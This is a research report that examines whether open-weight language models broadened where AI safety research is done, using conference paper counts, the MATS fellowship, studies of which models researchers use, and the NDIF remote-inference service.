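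*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts language-model papers by year. It uses Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to identify them from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers published at 77 leading computer-science conferences between 2019 and 2024. The count rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. Annual growth had slowed to 27% in 2022, then rose to 90% in 2023.

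The order of the leading countries hardly changed. The United States ranked first and China second every year. Britain ranked third every year except 2023, when it fell to fourth. Hong Kong, which Xia and colleagues count separately from mainland China, rose to fourth by 2024. South Korea, Singapore, Germany, India and Canada kept steady places in the top ten.

Rankings don't show the size of the gap between countries, so China could have moved from a distant second to a close one without changing places. They also depend on which papers are counted. American researchers lead at the selective conferences, but China is well ahead in ETO's much larger collection of more than 130,000 language-model articles, with 29% against 15% for the United States. India's steady rank at the conferences and low citation rate in safety suggest that its growth was mostly in less prominent venues.

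Xia and colleagues found a large change in the kind of institution that publishes. Google ranked first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 universities including Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University had moved to the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues suggest that access to open-source models, more collaboration with industry and a wider focus on AI within universities were likely reasons, but they don't test any of them. Access to models could plausibly explain why universities gained on companies that already had their own. It is a weaker explanation for one country gaining on another, because American universities could download the same models.

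## Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

ETO's category is broad enough to include a method for explaining a tuberculosis diagnosis. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset, uses a much narrower category and covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Reviewers at these conferences reject 70 to 80% of submissions. Of the 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026, the tracker classifies 2,328, or 4.2%, as AI safety research.

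The tracker's creators used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from China, to sort papers into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covers research on risks from the most capable models and from models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions. A second class covers truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, a third covers ethics and fairness, and a fourth, general capabilities, covers everything else. Much of what ETO counts as safety research therefore falls outside the tracker's safety class. For 2019 to 2024, the tracker has 585 safety papers and ETO has about 56,000 safety articles, though ETO also searches a far larger literature.

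| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so the omission probably affects the number of papers more than the percentage.

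Random labelling mistakes can't explain the growth, although a language model that reads only abstracts will make some, and the line between safety and neighbouring topics is blurred. Even if all nine of the 2019 safety papers were mislabelled, that would be an error rate of only 0.33% of that year's papers, and the same rate would account for about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026. A change in vocabulary is a more serious possible explanation, because "alignment" has become a common word for ordinary tuning to users' preferences, and the tracker files 457 papers under alignment training.

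The timing is roughly consistent with an effect of open weights. Submissions to ICLR and ICML 2023 closed before Meta released LLaMA that February, so NeurIPS 2023 was the first of these conferences whose authors could have used it. Safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, the largest proportional increase in the series. However, interest in ChatGPT could also explain this timing, since it would have reached the conferences after a similar delay.

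Interpretability is the largest of the tracker's 17 safety topics, with 657 papers. Alignment training comes next, followed by adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its failures. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness, the topics that depend most on access to weights, make up 61% of the safety papers. The tracker doesn't record which models the papers study, though, so some may use small models that the researchers trained themselves or a company's private models.

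The tracker also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. A newcomer's first project is probably more likely to appear in one of those than in the main NeurIPS programme. The tracker is therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research than of whether people in new places have started working on it.

### Growth outside the safety organisations

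The tracker also records safety papers' ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Each paper's first page and acknowledgements were searched for the listed names, and a language model judged whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text, about 600 had a confirmed tie to at least one name on the list.

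In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, but from 2019 to 2025 as a whole, about 450 of roughly 1,330 papers had a tie, or about a third. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. That share is around half that of the previous seven years, although the number of tied papers kept growing. The 804 papers without a tie in 2026 nearly equal the 880 or so from all the earlier years together.

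Some of the fall may come from gaps in the list. Its creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The error would be larger if the list had not kept up with new organisations, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical safety organisations has grown by 24% a year. Even so, a few missing organisations are unlikely to have written most of those 804 papers. Most of the field's growth at these conferences seems to come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

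The tracker records organisations, not countries, so growth in papers with no tie to its list isn't necessarily growth outside the Bay Area and London. A Stanford professor who works on interpretability with a government grant has no tie to the list, and neither does a doctoral student at Imperial College London with a university scholarship, though both work in or next to a hub. Papers from outside the hubs can also count as tied. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is on the list, so its papers count as tied although Montreal isn't a hub. A paper from a laboratory anywhere would also count as tied if it had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that 120 of the papers credit.

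Lists of safety organisations may also have geographic gaps. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations, and the only Chinese university group among them is at Peking University. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. He added that many academics work on safety without belonging to any organisation that uses the label. If the tracker's list has similar gaps, some of the 804 papers come from established groups in China and the San Francisco Bay Area.

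### Countries at the same conferences

Several analyses give countries for papers at these conferences, but they cover all papers, not only those on safety. They can serve as a rough baseline for how safety papers would be distributed if they came from the same places as other AI papers. The figures below are from *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, two pages on Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics.

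| Country | NeurIPS 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12,046 | 11,395 |
| United States | 9,058 | 5,251 |
| South Korea | 1,120 | 938 |
| United Kingdom | 1,044 | 551 |
| Germany | 924 | 474 |
| Singapore | 777 | 554 |
| Canada | 743 | 349 |
| Australia | 455 | 417 |

Paper Copilot doesn't state what it counts. The NeurIPS figures are too large to count papers, since the conference accepted only 5,275, so they are most likely authorships, with one credit for each author of each paper. The ICLR figures are harder to interpret because the conference accepted 5,343 of 19,809 submissions, and the country totals might include authors whose papers were rejected. Paper Copilot also warns that authors with missing or unclear affiliations may not appear under any country. China's lead over the United States is 1.3 to 1 in the first column and 2.2 to 1 in the second, but the unit is too uncertain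 for this to show that China's lead widened within a few months.

*Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) puts the two leaders in the opposite order, with the United States first and China second. The United Kingdom and Canada follow at a distance, and Africa and South America are almost absent. The paper uses full counting and data from Scopus, a database of publications, which held only 504 of the 3,703 papers ICLR accepted that year, or about 14%. The counting method also matters, since an authorship count favours countries whose papers have long author lists.

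Two analyses from the AI World project cover every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, conclude that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region. They also describe the world beyond the United States, China and Europe as rapidly narrowing the gap, and name Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, identify Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main centres. This list omits London, the second hub of safety research, so the geography of AI research in general is a poor guide to where safety research is done.

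A country's share of safety authorships depends on its share of all authorships and on how often its researchers choose safety as a topic. If American and Chinese authors at NeurIPS 2025 had written about safety equally often, China would have had a third more safety authorships than the United States. But ETO's figures suggest that safety's share of AI articles was three times as high in the United States as in China. If the same ratio held at NeurIPS, the United States would have had more than twice as many safety authorships as China. Overall authorship counts are therefore not enough to determine which country leads in safety research at these conferences, let alone whether the hubs' share has fallen.

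Nobody appears to have combined the country data with the tracker's safety papers. Doing so looks feasible because the tracker links each paper to its page on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews for these conferences, and the country analyses also draw on OpenReview. Someone could look up the affiliations on the 2,328 papers and compare each country's yearly share of them with its share of all accepted papers. If the base had widened, the hub countries' share of safety papers would have fallen, and by more than any fall in their share of all accepted papers.

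Praas and colleagues come closest to analysing research by both topic and place. They find that Europe specialises in explainable AI, which they associate with transparency, interpretability and safety. This specialisation is relative, so Europe could still produce fewer papers on the topic than China or the United States. The tracker also classes explainable AI separately from safety, and many of the papers behind Europe's specialisation may not be among its 2,328.

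### MATS and the pull of the hubs

The tracker credits MATS with leading 48 safety papers, the most of any organisation, ahead of Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. MATS is a fellowship that pairs people entering the field with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. Its rank partly reflects the tracker's rules. A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own staff led it, but a fellowship gets credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

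MATS accounts for about 2% of the tracker's safety papers, too few to explain the field's growth, but it is a well-documented example of how people become safety researchers and where they have to go to do it. It has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. In winter 2023–24, it accepted 63 of 429 applicants for a research phase in Berkeley, and only five of the 63 took part entirely from elsewhere. The notice for the summer 2026 programme, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, again places most fellows in Berkeley, with London as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa.

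Fellows can apply to continue their projects in an extension, which has usually been centred in London. Of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that 45% worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Those working remotely mostly cited visas and personal circumstances, and some were in the United States. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS encourages extension fellows to work from one of four "AI alignment hubs": London, Berkeley, Boston or Washington. They may work elsewhere if they can secure the funding.

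Less is known about where the participants come from. MATS accepts people of any nationality and covers their travel and visa costs. It has published breakdowns of applicants by education (*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*) and by gender and race (*Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*), but apparently not by country. Individual profiles show that at least some participants come from as far away as Australia. Joseph Bloom, a MATS fellow in the winter of 2023–24, has a degree from the University of Melbourne and now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body in London. Jay Bailey, another fellow, wrote that the programme left him eager to keep working when he got back to Australia, though his profile also lists a past job at the same institute.

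Most alumni stay in the field. MATS puts the share at 75% for those who finished before 2026, while another copy of its website gives 80% for all alumni. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay independently collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly and by eye, and people who left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

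These figures don't include locations. MATS says that more than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations. All seven named organisations have their headquarters in the Bay Area or London. Other alumni have joined Mila or university groups in Boston and New York. Without a full count, the fraction living in the hubs is unknown, but it is probably at least half.

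Some fellows would have liked to work elsewhere. Between 30 and 50% of the 16 members of the spring 2024 extension who answered a survey raised worries about visas and geography. MATS lists the lack of openings outside the Bay Area and the lack of local research communities, for example in India. Moving to a hub didn't guarantee a job. About five months after the extension ended, 3 of 18 respondents were unemployed, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had aimed for a frontier AI company and got in.

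### What MATS fellows needed besides a model

MATS doesn't publish the share of its projects that use open-weight models, but it must be substantial. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and few fellows would have had permission to examine the internals of a company's private model. In a prominent project from summer 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, Nina Panickssery and her co-authors changed that model's behaviour by altering its activations. Their paper won an award at a leading language-technology conference, and Panickssery then joined Anthropic. Other MATS research relies on closed models. A 2025 project, for instance, tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could exploit faults in blockchain contracts.

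Open weights meant that the Llama 2 project could in principle have been done in any city with a university computing cluster. But it came from a programme that brings people to Berkeley, and fellows' accounts suggest why. In winter 2023–24, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. Asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said they might have continued independent safety research without a mentor. They had evidently been able to start on their own but still wanted to come. Dan Valentine, a fellow who later joined Anthropic, credits his mentor with getting the team access to more models, a large computing budget and introductions to collaborators, so even access to models depended partly on personal connections.

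These views come from people who chose the programme and got in, so they probably overstate how much others need it. The application figures are stronger evidence. About 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026, and MATS made roughly 120 offers. All the applicants could have downloaded a Llama model. Many may not have been ready for research, but MATS has said that it turns away good applicants because it lacks funding and mentors' time, and it considers mentors' time the tighter limit. This supports the view that open weights removed one obstacle, access to models, but left a bigger one, the shortage of mentors.

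Open weights may still have helped people outside the hubs. Someone in Bangalore can use an open model to produce a small interpretability result that strengthens their application to MATS. In that case, the weights have helped widen the pool from which the hubs recruit, but the set of places that produce safety research stays the same, or shrinks if the person would otherwise have started a group at home.

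Counting papers by affiliation can show where authors work or where their organization is registered, but not where they grew up. If each of the 36 people in the spring 2024 MATS extension had written one paper alone, crediting each paper to the city where its author worked would give about 16 to London, 4 to Berkeley and 16 to various other places. If they had all listed MATS as their affiliation, a database would probably credit all 36 papers to the United States, where MATS is a registered charity, including any written in India.

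## Which researchers use open-weight models

The conference tracker records the topics of safety papers but not which models the researchers studied. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, recorded the models used in papers from every scientific field, but didn't identify which papers were about safety. He searched the full text of 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself. He then compared the papers from Chinese institutions with the rest.

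### Telling use from mention

A paper can name Llama without using it, so a simple word search would count too many papers. Dunivin drew up a list of 98 model families, a family being one developer's line of models, such as GPT or Qwen. At least one name from the list appeared in about 340,000 papers. He then applied three automatic filters:

- One checked that the word really referred to a language model, since "solar" usually means the sun and not the model called SOLAR. This removed about 119,000 papers.
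- Another read the surrounding passage to judge whether the paper's own authors had used the model or were only discussing it. This removed about 42,000.
- The last looked for statements in which authors disclose that ChatGPT helped them polish their prose or write code. This removed about 11,000, and limiting the dates removed the remainder.

The filter that identifies use of open-weight models matters most. Dunivin's team labelled 150 passages by hand, and labels from the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash matched theirs on 92%. The team then used DeepSeek to label 1,500 passages and trained SciBERT on them, a much smaller model that could process the whole collection with little compute. SciBERT's labels matched DeepSeek's 89% of the time.

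The 89% is how often SciBERT agreed with DeepSeek, another language model, rather than with a human reader. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, SciBERT would agree with a human reader about 82% of the time. Labelling every passage as "use" would have matched DeepSeek 74% of the time, because DeepSeek gave that label to 1,110 of the 1,500 passages.

The risk of error also grows with each mention of a model, because SciBERT needs to misclassify only one passage for the paper to be counted as using that model. A paper that uses only Qwen but discusses GPT and Llama at length in its introduction could be counted as comparing three families. The figures for papers that compare models are therefore probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

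### Which models they use

About 40% of the papers use one model family and 60% use several. Dunivin separates them because the choice means different things. Someone testing a new method on six models will include some open ones for breadth, whereas someone who uses only one family has had to pick. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
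|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Open-weight models are now common in research. About 32,000 of the 45,000 papers from a six-month period (72%) used at least one open-weight model family. In 2023, GPT alone accounted for 80.9% of papers that used a single model family.

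Most of the recent growth comes from Chinese models. Llama's share of papers that use a single model family peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell, while Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in 2026. This is a change in who supplies the models, which can happen without any change in where the researchers are, as when a group in Toronto switches from Llama to Qwen.

Not all of these researchers needed the weights. Unlike Miller and colleagues, Dunivin includes papers whose researchers only prompted a model, so a paper based on a few questions to Qwen counts the same as one based on recordings of its activations. Dunivin's 44.0% and 87.2% are therefore upper limits on the share of papers that depended on downloadable weights.

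### Papers from Chinese institutions

To study who chooses open models, Dunivin used the 48,129 single-family papers for which he knew the country of the first or last author. In many fields, the first author does most of the work and the last author runs the group. Open-weight use among these papers rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in the first half of 2026.

He divided that rise among three groups of papers. Papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution contributed 10.2 of the 23.1 points, or 44%, though they made up only a quarter of the 2026 papers. Papers from elsewhere with a Chinese-named first or last author contributed 3.7 points, and papers with no observed link to China contributed 9.2. That last increase is also substantial, so open models were catching on outside China too.

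A group can raise the overall figure by using open models more often or by writing a larger share of the papers. Only the second would be a geographic shift in research. Dunivin attributes 23.9 points of the rise to more frequent use and −0.8 to changes in the groups' shares. On these figures, the rise came entirely from researchers in each group choosing open models more often, though missing data could affect the estimate for shares the most.

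Dunivin then held publication date and research area constant and found that the odds of using an open model were 2.23 times as high for papers with a Chinese affiliation (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.34). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the difference in probability is smaller than 2.23 times. For example, if 25% of papers without a Chinese affiliation used an open model, their odds would be 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 0.74 for papers with one, which is a probability of 43% (0.74 ÷ 1.74), or 1.7 times as high.

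Part of the raw difference arises because Chinese researchers publish more in areas where open models are popular anyway. The ratio was higher, at 2.87, before Dunivin adjusted for research area.

A further analysis separates Chinese open models from all others. These are the estimated probabilities for 2026, adjusted for research area, with the last row calculated as the remainder:

| Model chosen | Chinese institution | No China link |
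|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Closed | 47.9% | 72.3% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions use open-weight models more often than other researchers do, and Chinese models account for the whole difference. Dunivin concludes that openness itself doesn't attract these researchers, because if it did, they would also choose Llama or Mistral more often.

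This inference is weaker than it looks. A single-family paper uses only one model family, so choosing Qwen rules out Llama. Among papers that did not choose a Chinese open model, 24% of the Chinese papers used another open model (15.0 ÷ 62.9), compared with 20% of those with no China link (18.5 ÷ 90.8). That gap is small and could have other causes, but it is in the opposite direction from the one in the table.

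Dunivin acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of price, performance, language, access and institutional support. Of these, only access matters for the claim about open weights. Qwen made new work possible if a researcher in Shanghai couldn't get an account with an American company, but not if she could have used GPT and chose Qwen because she found it better at Chinese.

### What this says about geography

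The study distinguishes only between China and everywhere else. Berkeley and Nairobi are both in the group with no China link, so that group's 9.2 points could in principle have come entirely from the Bay Area and London.

It also measures the share of papers that use open models, which is a poor guide to how many researchers have entered the field. If a laboratory in Munich prompted GPT in 2023 and Llama in 2026, it would raise the open share without adding any researchers. And if Llama and ChatGPT each drew a thousand newcomers into research, the open share might not change.

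Safety research is a small part of the total, and the data doesn't separate it from other work. Among papers that use a single model family, 56% are mainly about computer science, 12% about medicine and 8% about the social sciences. A hospital that uses Qwen to sort patients' notes counts the same as a team studying how Qwen represents deception. The analysis of affiliations also leaves out papers that use several families, so it would miss an interpretability project that tested its method on both Llama and Gemma.

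Miller and colleagues break down the papers that needed the weights by country. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, followed by Britain and Canada with 6% of papers each, Singapore with 5% and Switzerland with 4%. The sample consists of well-cited papers, which favours established groups, so someone starting out in a new place would seldom appear in it.

### The missing countries

Dunivin took authors' countries from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. The catalogue's entries for the papers themselves gave a country for only 42.6% of single-family papers. He raised this to 77.1% by looking up the authors' profiles and using any affiliation listed for the year of publication. The gaps that remain are far from random:

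| Single-family papers | Country known |
|---|---|
| Closed models | 82.1% |
| Open-weight models | 65.9% |
| Qwen, all years | 49.6% |
| Qwen, 2026 | 39.5% |

Of the 3,544 papers in early 2026 that used only Qwen, about 2,100 have no known country. This is why open-weight use in 2026 is 44.0% among all papers that used one model family but 35.8% among those with affiliations. The difference implies that a paper using an open model was roughly 30% less likely to have a known country than one using a closed model.

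OpenAlex also lacks affiliation data for many papers on other topics. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) puts country coverage at 56% for the whole catalogue, and *Beyond openness* (2025) found that only 44% of articles from Chinese journals had a linked institution. Jahn notes on the blog *Scholcomm Analytics* that users reported a drop in affiliation data after OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025. The drop may explain some of the missing countries in 2026, but probably not the difference between open and closed models.

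Through 2025, papers by authors with Chinese names were slightly more likely than other papers to have a country recorded in OpenAlex. In 2026 they were much less likely to have one (62.8%, compared with 77.2% of other papers). Dunivin thinks this probably reflects a larger number of new Chinese researchers, although the way OpenAlex collects its data could also be responsible.

His method fills gaps in the data using the catalogue's existing records on each author. A student in Nairobi who has just published her first paper has no earlier records to use. If he is right, newcomers would drop out of the sample more often than established researchers, and any count by country would understate research in places where it is just beginning.

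### The analysis that someone could do

Dunivin says the public files contain his list of models, all 3.6 million places where a model's name appeared, the filters' decisions and the code. They don't include the full articles, which other researchers would have to obtain separately. The files are enough to investigate the much more specific question of which countries produce the safety papers that depend on open weights.

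An analyst would first use the titles and abstracts of the 157,446 papers to pick out those on safety, as the conference tracker did with a language model. Even if only 2% qualified, about 3,000 papers would remain. The analyst would then read how each paper used its models and separate those that needed the weights from those that didn't. Comparing how the two groups grew inside and outside the hubs would give most of the triple difference. To measure entry, the analyst would also have to check whether each institution had published safety research before.

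The main dataset begins in January 2023, only a month before LLaMA came out, so it offers little basis for a before-and-after comparison. The larger collection Dunivin drew it from has about 9,800 more dated papers, most of them presumably from before 2023. Those could serve as a rough baseline, although few of them would be about safety.

The missing country data looks easier to fill in. COMET (2026) is a public dataset of author affiliations, extracted from the papers themselves rather than from a catalogue. It covers every paper posted by December 2025 on arXiv, the main website for computer-science preprints. It misses the 2026 papers, where the gaps are worst, but the same method would work on them. The extraction used a small version of Qwen, so it doesn't require an expensive model.

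Miller and colleagues have published their annotations of 258 papers, about 70 of which examined a model's internals. A smaller, quicker project would be to count the countries listed on those 70. This would give a first, though dated, picture of where interpretability research on open models comes from.

Nobody appears to have published any of these analyses for AI safety research. The closest equivalent is in software engineering. In *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,918 papers in two tracks of the field's leading conference from 2019 to 2026. They recorded the authors' countries and, for the 488 papers based on language models, whether the models were open or commercial.

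Their national comparison agrees with Dunivin's. Among papers from 2023 onwards, 90% of those written entirely at Chinese institutions used at least one open model, compared with 65% of those written entirely at American ones.

The number of countries at the conference rose from 44 in 2019–2022 to 53 in 2023–2026, but only 38 of the 53 contributed to research on language models. Of the other 15, six are in Europe, four in South America, three in Asia and two in Africa. The lower count for language models is partly due to the number of papers. There were 456 on language models in the later period and 766 on other subjects, and a smaller set of papers will usually include fewer countries. Concentration within countries is stronger evidence that the new field is narrower than the old one, as seven American institutions appear on over half of the American language-model papers.

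Williams and colleagues also looked at newcomers, which hardly any other study of model choice has done. They defined these as institutions that published at the conference in 2026 but not in the previous seven years. Newcomers relied on open weights less than established institutions did, which is the opposite of what would be expected if open weights were what let new institutions in. Of the 59 language-model papers with an author from a newcomer institution, 28.8% used only commercial models, compared with 18.4% of the other language-model papers that year.

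The sample is small (28.8% of 59 papers is 17), and 24 of the 64 newcomer institutions were companies, which tend to prefer commercial models. An institution new to one conference may have published elsewhere for years. Much software engineering research needs only prompts, whereas interpretability research needs the weights, so newcomers to safety research could behave quite differently. Still, an API account is often easier to start with for researchers who have no graphics processors and nobody to maintain them.

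## The National Deep Inference Fabric and the cost of studying large models

People who use a model through an API pay for each request and the company supplies the hardware, but people who download a model have to find their own. The largest open-weight models don't fit on any single graphics processor (GPU). The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), keeps large models running on shared machines and lets researchers experiment on their internals over the internet. It could help most in places with little hardware, if researchers there can use it.

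### How much memory a model needs

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so a researcher needs enough GPU memory to hold all the weights. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB), before it has processed a single word. High-end research GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have 80 GB each, which gives these minimums:

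| Parameters | Memory to load the model | 80 GB GPUs needed | Memory to fine-tune every weight | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 64 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 560 GB | 7 |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 10 | 3,200 GB | 40 |

Fine-tuning a model takes at least four times as much memory as loading it, because the computer also stores a gradient for every weight and the most common training method keeps two running averages per weight. At two bytes per number, the total is eight bytes per weight. Many researchers use more memory to store the averages more precisely, or save memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

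An attack that alters the model's input doesn't need a gradient for every weight. But to compute the gradient for the input, the computer works backwards through the layers, and it has to store each layer's intermediate results until it reaches that layer. The memory this takes grows with the length of the prompts and the number of prompts in a batch.

Recorded activations can take up more space than the model. For each token (a word or part of a word), each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B outputs 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, this is about 0.26 MB per token, or 260 GB for a million tokens, 16 times the size of the model. Researchers usually save activations only from the layers they need and can move them to disk, but they still have to store and transfer the data.

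Real projects need more than these minimums. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a German research server with eight GPUs of 48 GB each. Two GPUs were assigned to a model with 8 billion parameters, five to one with 70 billion, and the last to the smallest version of GPT-2, so three models filled the server.

Studying a model with 400 billion parameters usually means splitting it across several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes research beyond 70 billion parameters as a leap in technical complexity, because scientists have to fit their experiments around the code that divides up the model. Compressing each weight to half a byte would shrink the model from 800 GB to 200 GB, but it changes the weights slightly. Heithoff and colleagues planned to study how much this affects interpretability results.

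### The hardware that researchers have

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Four GPUs with 80 GB each can load a model with 70 billion parameters but have less than half the memory needed for one with 400 billion.

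Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and those counts tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the published count with the author's own. The author reported more GPUs than the paper did in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that the paper left out. The sample includes only accepted papers, so it can't show how many people gave up on a project because they had no GPUs.

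The United States and China published the most papers. Hao and colleagues credited each paper to the first institution and country listed for its senior author, and multinational companies to the country of their headquarters. A paper led from Google's office in Zurich or Bangalore would count as American. Google and Microsoft published more of these papers than any other institution, so crediting papers to a company's headquarters could inflate the American total considerably. A paper by a student in Nairobi with a supervisor at MIT would also count as American.

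An earlier study, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), examined the gap in hardware between companies and universities. It analysed 650 notable AI models and classed as large those in the top quarter for computing power among models of their time. Universities produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

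A professor at Berkeley and a lecturer in Nairobi are both on the university side of this divide, though the professor probably has far more GPUs. The divide therefore only partly matches the one between the hubs and everywhere else. The hubs' advantage in hardware comes largely from their companies.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that universities were turning to models that companies had trained and released. Google published BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its variants more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Open weights helped established university groups keep studying language models that most of them could no longer afford to train, but this isn't evidence that researchers in new places entered the field.

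### The gap between the models people study and the models they can download

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, examined whether interpretability researchers were keeping up with the growth of open-weight models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed surveys, tutorials, software reports, works published before 2019 and works without experiments on models. They also removed papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models that weren't transformers, the design behind most language models. They then noted the largest model in each of the remaining 184 papers.

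Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since LLaMA came out, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more. Older models often had no published score, so the researchers used the scores of models of similar size as estimates.

The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

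The second ratio could have arisen even if researchers had moved to larger models. In an invented example, if the median model studied grew from 300 million parameters to 3 billion while the median model released grew from 810 million to 31 billion, the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 10.3 even though researchers were studying models ten times as large. Publication delays add to the gap, since a paper that appears in 2024 often describes experiments on a model from 2023. The 184 papers also come from the reference list of a single review, which probably favours well-known work.

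These figures stop in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract about the service, repeats in general terms that most studies focus on small models because of limited computing power. The 2024 survey still suggests that releasing a large model isn't enough to get outsiders to study it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think hardware and engineering are part of the reason. They had some interest in finding this problem, since they had built a service to solve it, but the memory requirements make their explanation plausible.

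### How NNsight and the shared server work

NNsight is a free software library that records a researcher's experiment and can send it to NDIF, where the model is already running. Many researchers already know most of the commands because NNsight extends PyTorch, a standard AI programming library.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher writes two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". She then writes an instruction to replace the activations for "Louvre" at a certain layer with those for "Colosseum".

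Before running this instruction, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a record of each operation and where in the model it reads or writes data. NNsight sends the graph and the prompts to the server, which runs the model, makes the swap at the chosen layer and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In this example, the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome, which is evidence that the copied activations carry information about the landmark's location.

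The researcher's computer never holds the weights, so a laptop is enough. She can also compute gradients or train a small add-on to the model. Her changes apply only to her own run, so the next researcher still gets the original model.

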